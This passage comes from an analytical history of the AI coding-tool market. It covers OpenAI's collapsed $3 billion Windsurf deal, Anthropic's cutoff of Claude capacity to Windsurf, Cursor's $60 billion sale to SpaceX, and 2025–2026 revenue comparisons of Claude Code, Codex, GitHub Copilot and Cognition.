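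OpenAI confirmed part of the story in July, when the deal collapsed. A spokesperson told Fortune that an exclusivity period for the $3 billion acquisition, which had begun in May, was over. During such a period, the seller promises not to negotiate with other buyers. The May "agreement" may therefore have been a price and a promise to keep negotiating, with the final contract still unsigned. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) still called it an agreement, while Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo, in *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP*, called it discussions.

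### Why the Cursor talks failed

Sources differ on why OpenAI failed to buy Cursor. Garfinkle, citing TechCrunch, writes that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, wasn't interested in being bought "even by OpenAI", and ITPro also reports that it walked away because it wanted to stay independent. Ashley and Patience instead state, without giving a source, that the companies couldn't agree on a price. Tech Edition's *OpenAI looked at Cursor before moving to buy Windsurf for US$3B* (2025) speculates that Anysphere's valuation of nearly $10 billion made a deal less likely.

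Neither account has a named source. More outlets give the independence account, but they may all be repeating TechCrunch, so they shouldn't be counted separately. The independence account still seems more reliable. Ashley and Patience's article has other factual errors besides the "announced" deal, such as dating Microsoft's 2018 purchase of GitHub to 2024. Anysphere also acted like a company that wanted independence, raising $900 million from investors at a $9 billion valuation in May 2025.

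But Anysphere's wish for independence had limits, since it later sold to SpaceX. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion, nearly seven times the 2025 valuation. The two accounts can both be true, since founders can want to stay independent and also think the price is too low. Cursor's revenue was doubling every few months in early 2025, so any offer that looked fair in March would have looked too low by June.

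### Whether $3 billion was too much

Investors often compare fast-growing software companies by dividing the price by ARR. This table does so with the competing ARR figures for Windsurf and Cursor. The $53 million figure is based on the assumption that Windsurf grew steadily from February to July.

| Company and price | ARR used | Price ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, $3 billion | $40M (February 2025) | 75 |
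| Windsurf, $3 billion | $53M (April, calculated) | 57 |
| Windsurf, $3 billion | $82M (July) | 37 |
| Windsurf, $3 billion | $100M (April, unnamed sources) | 30 |
| Cursor, $9 billion | $200M (March) | 45 |
| Cursor, $9 billion | $300M (April) | 30 |
| Cursor, $9 billion | Over $500M (June) | Under 18 |

With the February and March figures, OpenAI was paying 75 times ARR for Windsurf when investors were paying 45 times for Cursor. Asplund made much the same comparison and concluded that OpenAI was moving aggressively to catch up. With the highest April figures, OpenAI and Cursor's investors were both paying 30 times ARR. The $82 million figure makes Windsurf look cheaper than Cursor did in March, but it includes four extra months of growth.

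Windsurf's price was a third of Cursor's, but its ARR was probably only 15% to 25% of Cursor's in the first half of 2025. At that ratio, OpenAI agreed to pay between 1.3 and 2.2 times as much for each dollar of ARR as it would have at Cursor's price. Cursor was also growing faster, which would normally justify a higher multiple for Cursor.

However, OpenAI couldn't have bought Cursor for $9 billion. Investors bought a minority stake at that valuation, and buyers usually have to pay extra for control of a company. Anysphere might have refused $15 billion. Windsurf was for sale, although it was expensive for its size.

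### Building or buying

OpenAI was already building its own coding tools. On 16 April 2025, the same week the Windsurf talks became public, it released Codex CLI, an open-source coding agent that developers run from the command line. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI was releasing it because its new o3 and o4-mini models were "super good at coding" and Codex CLI would make them easier to use. Ashley and Patience add that OpenAI's leaders had talked about a more ambitious agent, A-SWE, that would build whole applications, test them and write the documentation.

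OpenAI could have made an editor too. VS Code was free to copy, and Codeium had launched its own version only five months earlier. Buying Windsurf instead had several disadvantages besides the price:

- Windsurf's users could leave easily, and many of them wanted a competitor's model.
- OpenAI would be competing with companies that its own Startup Fund had backed, including Anysphere. Those companies were also customers, and they might send more of their requests to Anthropic or Google.
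- It would compete more directly with GitHub Copilot, which belonged to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology became an obstacle to the deal, according to two people who spoke to Kruppa and colleagues.
- Ashley and Patience expected regulators to look closely at the deal.

The best argument for buying Windsurf was that it would save OpenAI time. Cursor was growing so fast that spending six months on a new editor would have left OpenAI much further behind. Windsurf already had a working agent, users and a sales team. It also had its security approvals, and getting those takes much longer than forking VS Code.

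Codex CLI was not a direct substitute for Windsurf, because it suited developers who were comfortable with the command line, while Windsurf suited people who wanted to see and review each change in an editor. *Your Robot Dev Team*, a 2025 newsletter article on OpenAI's coding tools, mentions Codex CLI alongside the Windsurf negotiations. OpenAI could also afford both, since investors had valued it at $300 billion in March 2025 and Windsurf would have cost about 1% of that.

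The case for buying was therefore reasonable, but it depended on developers continuing to use AI mainly in editors. OpenAI was not relying on that. On 16 May, less than two weeks after Bloomberg reported the agreement, it launched Codex, a cloud-based agent that could work on several tasks at once without the developer having an editor open.

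## Claude Code, Codex and what became of Windsurf

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February 2025, before OpenAI launched its cloud agent, and made it generally available on 22 May, together with the Claude 4 models. OpenAI and Anthropic were now competing with companies that bought their models, including Windsurf and Cursor's maker, Anysphere.

### Agents that don't need an editor

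Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. To rename a function that appears in twelve files, the developer opens the project folder in the terminal, starts Claude Code and types the request. The agent finds the old name with ordinary search commands, without building an index first. It then edits the files and tests the changes in much the same loop as Cascade or Cursor's agent, asking permission along the way.

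Claude Code left out most of the editor features around that loop, such as autocomplete and the file browser. Developers could read the changes in the terminal or open them in any editor.

Claude Code was easy to try because it ran in a terminal, alongside whatever editor a developer already used, while Codeium had to persuade people to change editors. Developers could even run Claude Code in Windsurf's terminal pane, paying Anthropic for the agent and using Windsurf's free plan for the rest.

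Codex came in two forms. Codex CLI worked on the developer's machine, much like Claude Code. The cloud version copied the project into a sealed environment on OpenAI's servers and returned a finished change, with a log of the commands and test results. OpenAI said a task usually took 1 to 30 minutes. This suits a well-defined job like the renaming, but an editor is easier to work in when the developer expects to change course halfway through.

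Claude Code grew very quickly, and Anthropic announced in September 2025 that the product's run-rate revenue had passed $500 million, about six times Windsurf's ARR when it was sold. Codex started slowly, with only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, according to *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The article attributes the slow start to poor Windows support and OpenAI's early treatment of Codex as a research project. After a desktop app came out in February, Codex passed 5 million weekly users by June, as OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports. About a fifth of them were office workers, not developers.

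### Why a lab could charge less

Anthropic added Claude Code to its $100 and $200 monthly subscriptions in May 2025 and to its $20 plan in June. OpenAI also included Codex in ChatGPT subscriptions. Code editor companies that bought the same models had trouble matching these prices.

Suppose a developer uses $300 worth of Claude in a month at list prices. An editor company with a 20% discount pays Anthropic $240 for that use, so it loses money if it charges the developer less. If running the model costs Anthropic $120, Anthropic can sell the same use for $200 and keep $80. These numbers are invented, but the editor company is at a real disadvantage because its costs include Anthropic's profit.

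Anthropic would have made $120 from this developer as a supplier. But a Cursor user could switch from Claude to an OpenAI model in a menu, while Claude Code came with Anthropic's models. Giving up $40 could be worthwhile if it kept the developer from moving to another lab's models.

Flat prices were risky for the labs too. When a lab is short of chips, heavy subscribers use capacity that the lab could have sold at list price. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude Code and mentioned a customer who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Windsurf had also underestimated how much its heaviest users would use, but it had to pay a lab for that usage.

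By the summer of 2026, the labs were competing on usage limits. OpenAI suspended its five-hour limits in July. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Anthropic extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users for its agents. An independent editor company would have had to buy any extra usage it gave away.

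### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf's supply problems became serious when Claude 4 came out in May 2025. Cursor offered the new models from the first day, but Windsurf users could get them only with their own Anthropic key, which meant paying per token.

On 3 June, Varun Mohan wrote on X that Anthropic had given Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models as well. He said Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the capacity. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI and that it was short of computing power.

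Anthropic cut off Windsurf but not Cursor, and the main difference between the two was that OpenAI was about to own Windsurf. The shortage was real, but it doesn't explain the choice, because Cursor was a much bigger customer. Cursor was also the bigger competitor to Claude Code, so competition doesn't explain it either. Kaplan said he expected to work with Cursor for a long time.

Windsurf responded in three ways:

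- It bought some Claude capacity from other providers, and warned that paying users might still have trouble getting it.
- It removed Claude for free and trial users unless they brought their own key.
- It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, from 1 credit per prompt to 0.75.

Using Claude in Windsurf with one's own API key was expensive. Cursor's June 2025 price change implied a rate of about 9 cents a request, at which 500 requests would cost $45 on top of any Windsurf subscription. Cursor's Pro plan cost $20. Anyone who mainly wanted Claude had a good reason to leave Windsurf, though no published figure shows how many did.

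Windsurf had one alternative of its own, the SWE-1 family of models, which it had launched on 15 May, before Mohan announced the cut. SWE-1 was a model for agent work, SWE-1-lite replaced the old fallback model Cascade Base, and the small, fast SWE-1-mini predicted the developer's next edit. Windsurf trained them on unfinished work as well as completed code, because developers often call on an agent halfway through a change.

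Windsurf said SWE-1 was roughly as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at reasoning with tools and cheaper to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost a year old by then, and Anthropic released Claude 4 a week later. SWE-1 gave Windsurf a usable agent that did not depend on access to another lab's models, but it could not replace the newest Claude.

### The break-up in July 2025

OpenAI's exclusivity period lapsed in July 2025. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were reportedly an obstacle to the deal, since they could have given Microsoft, which owns GitHub Copilot, access to Windsurf's technology. Google then agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, without taking a stake in the company. Three days later, Cognition announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf, including the editor, the brand and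 the remaining employees. Cognition had last been valued at $4 billion, according to a staff note by Windsurf's interim chief executive, Jeff Wang, that Cognition published.

When Cognition announced that it was buying Windsurf, about six weeks after Mohan's post, it said Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pending ownership had been the main problem, because Anthropic was still short of capacity and announced weekly limits on Claude Code later that month.

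SWE-1 was in a more awkward position because the people who knew most about the models were probably gone. Wang told employees that Windsurf had lost its research team. But Cognition had its own researchers, and it released SWE-1.5 in October 2025. It trained the model from an open-weight base and emphasised speed, running it on specialised chips at up to 950 tokens a second.

Wang also wrote in the note that a developer would plan a task in Windsurf, delegate parts of it to several copies of Devin, and do the hardest parts by hand with autocomplete and Cascade. The editor would then combine the pieces. Renaming the editor Devin Desktop in June 2026 fitted this plan but ended the Windsurf brand after only nineteen months.

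### Cursor's sale to SpaceX

Cursor remained independent for another year, and its revenue kept growing. Sacra's *Cursor* estimates its annualised revenue at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 and $4 billion in May 2026. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, gives $2 billion for February and $3 billion for the end of April. A $1 billion rise in a month looks steep, so Sacra's May estimate may be somewhat high or use a broader definition of revenue.

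Cursor also became more of an enterprise product, which had been Windsurf's speciality. Large companies provided about 60% of Cursor's revenue by 2026, according to Sacra. More than 3,000 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year.

Cursor still depended mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both selling rival agents. The Decoder suggests that this made a rich owner more attractive. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) explains that SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February and that xAI's Grok models were behind at writing code. Cursor needed computing power to train its own models, and SpaceX needed a coding product and people who could build one.

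In April SpaceX disclosed an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion or pursue a separate partnership. It signed a binding agreement in June and completed the purchase on 14 August, paying entirely in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs and could offer better models at lower cost.

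OpenAI then decided to stop supplying Cursor with models, which caused the same kind of trouble Windsurf had in 2025. Cursor was better prepared because it had its own Composer models and the Grok models built with SpaceX, including Grok 4.6, which came out the week the sale closed.

### The competitors by December 2026

The newest figures come from different months and measure different things, so the table can't serve as a ranking.

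| Product or company | Figure | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Over $14B annualised revenue | June 2026 | 虎嗅网, which names no source |
| Codex | About 20M weekly users | August 2026 | OpenAI's head of Codex, via 虎嗅网 |
| Cursor | $4B annualised revenue | May 2026 | Estimate: Sacra |
| GitHub Copilot | 4.7M paying subscribers | January 2026 | Company: Microsoft |
| Cognition, including the former Windsurf editor | Over $1.4B revenue run rate | December 2026 | Company: Cognition |

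The June figure for Claude Code comes from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The article also gives about $2.5 billion for February, over $6 billion for the end of March and over $10 billion for the end of April. The February figure matches the one in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, where an analyst calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

The later figures are at least plausible. If Claude Code's run rate rose steadily between those points, reaching $14 billion at the end of June, it brought in roughly $2.7 billion in the second quarter. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) puts Anthropic's total revenue for that quarter at $11.5 billion, which would make Claude Code's share a little under 25%. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the public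 version of the filing, which is consistent with that quarterly total if its $16.3 billion covers the first half of 2026.

Sacra estimates that Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025. By the end of April 2026, it had more than three times Cursor's revenue, if both figures are right. Its growth then slowed. TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm cited by 虎嗅网, measured 5.2% growth over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex. Anthropic's total revenue was still growing fast, rising 45% from the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing Bloomberg).

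The August count of 20 million Codex users probably overstates its popularity among programmers, because it may well include people who never write code. In July 2026, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. OpenAI's July milestones counted users of both products together. Internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC also showed about 20 million weekly users for the coding and work agents combined.

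Codex's revenue is even less clear. Sacra estimates it at $1 billion annualised for January 2026. With about 600,000 weekly users, that would be around $139 per user per month, which is high for a product that came with a $20 subscription. Either large companies were paying much more or the estimate includes revenue from other OpenAI products.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in January 2026 that GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers, up 75% in a year. If they paid the $18.50 a month implied by the late-2024 figures, Copilot was earning about $1 billion a year. Cursor had probably passed it in revenue by then, although Copilot was still growing well.

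It is hard to tell from SpaceX's accounts how much Cursor has grown since the sale. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. But that total includes Grok, X and computing capacity leased to other companies, and SpaceX owned Cursor for only the last 48 days of the quarter. At its May rate of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have added about $530 million in that time, or 7% of the segment's revenue.

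Morgan Stanley's forecast suggests faster growth. Its analysts thought Cursor could bring SpaceX about $2.5 billion in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027, according to Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX’s $60 billion cursor bet could fuel AI growth*. If they assumed the deal would close in mid-August, the 2026 figure implies average annualized revenue of about $6.5 billion for the rest of that year. The forecast came out before OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor.

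Cognition's run rate rose from $492 million in May 2026 to almost $900 million in September, according to the company's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). On 3 December, Cognition (2026) reported a run rate of more than $1.4 billion and a valuation of $78 billion.

May is the best month for comparing Cognition with Cursor because figures are available for both companies. Cognition's run rate that month was about 12% of Cursor's. The previous summer, Windsurf's $82 million and Devin's estimated $73 million had together equaled about 31% of Cursor's ARR. So the combined company grew quickly but lost ground to Cursor in its first year. It may have regained some since, as its December run rate would be about 22% of Cursor's if Cursor was near the $6.5 billion implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast.

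Investors valued Cognition at a much higher multiple of revenue than SpaceX did Cursor. Cognition's $78 billion valuation was about 56 times its run rate, while SpaceX's $60 billion was 15 times Cursor's estimated revenue in May, or 20 times its revenue in April, when SpaceX disclosed the option. One possible reason is that Cognition describes itself as an "independent agent lab" that can combine models from different providers, which Cursor can no longer do as freely. The gap may owe as much to timing, because the market had become more optimistic about agents by December.

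It is unclear how much of Cognition's business comes from the old Windsurf editor. Cognition's September and December posts give no separate revenue or user numbers for it, and most of the usage they describe is Devin's, such as the code changes Devin submits. If the editor's ARR had stayed at the $82 million it had at the sale, it would account for about 6% of the December run rate. It could easily have grown well beyond that, or shrunk as customers moved to Devin. Bundling would make the split hard to calculate even for Cognition, because a company that pays for Devin may use the editor only because it comes with the contract.
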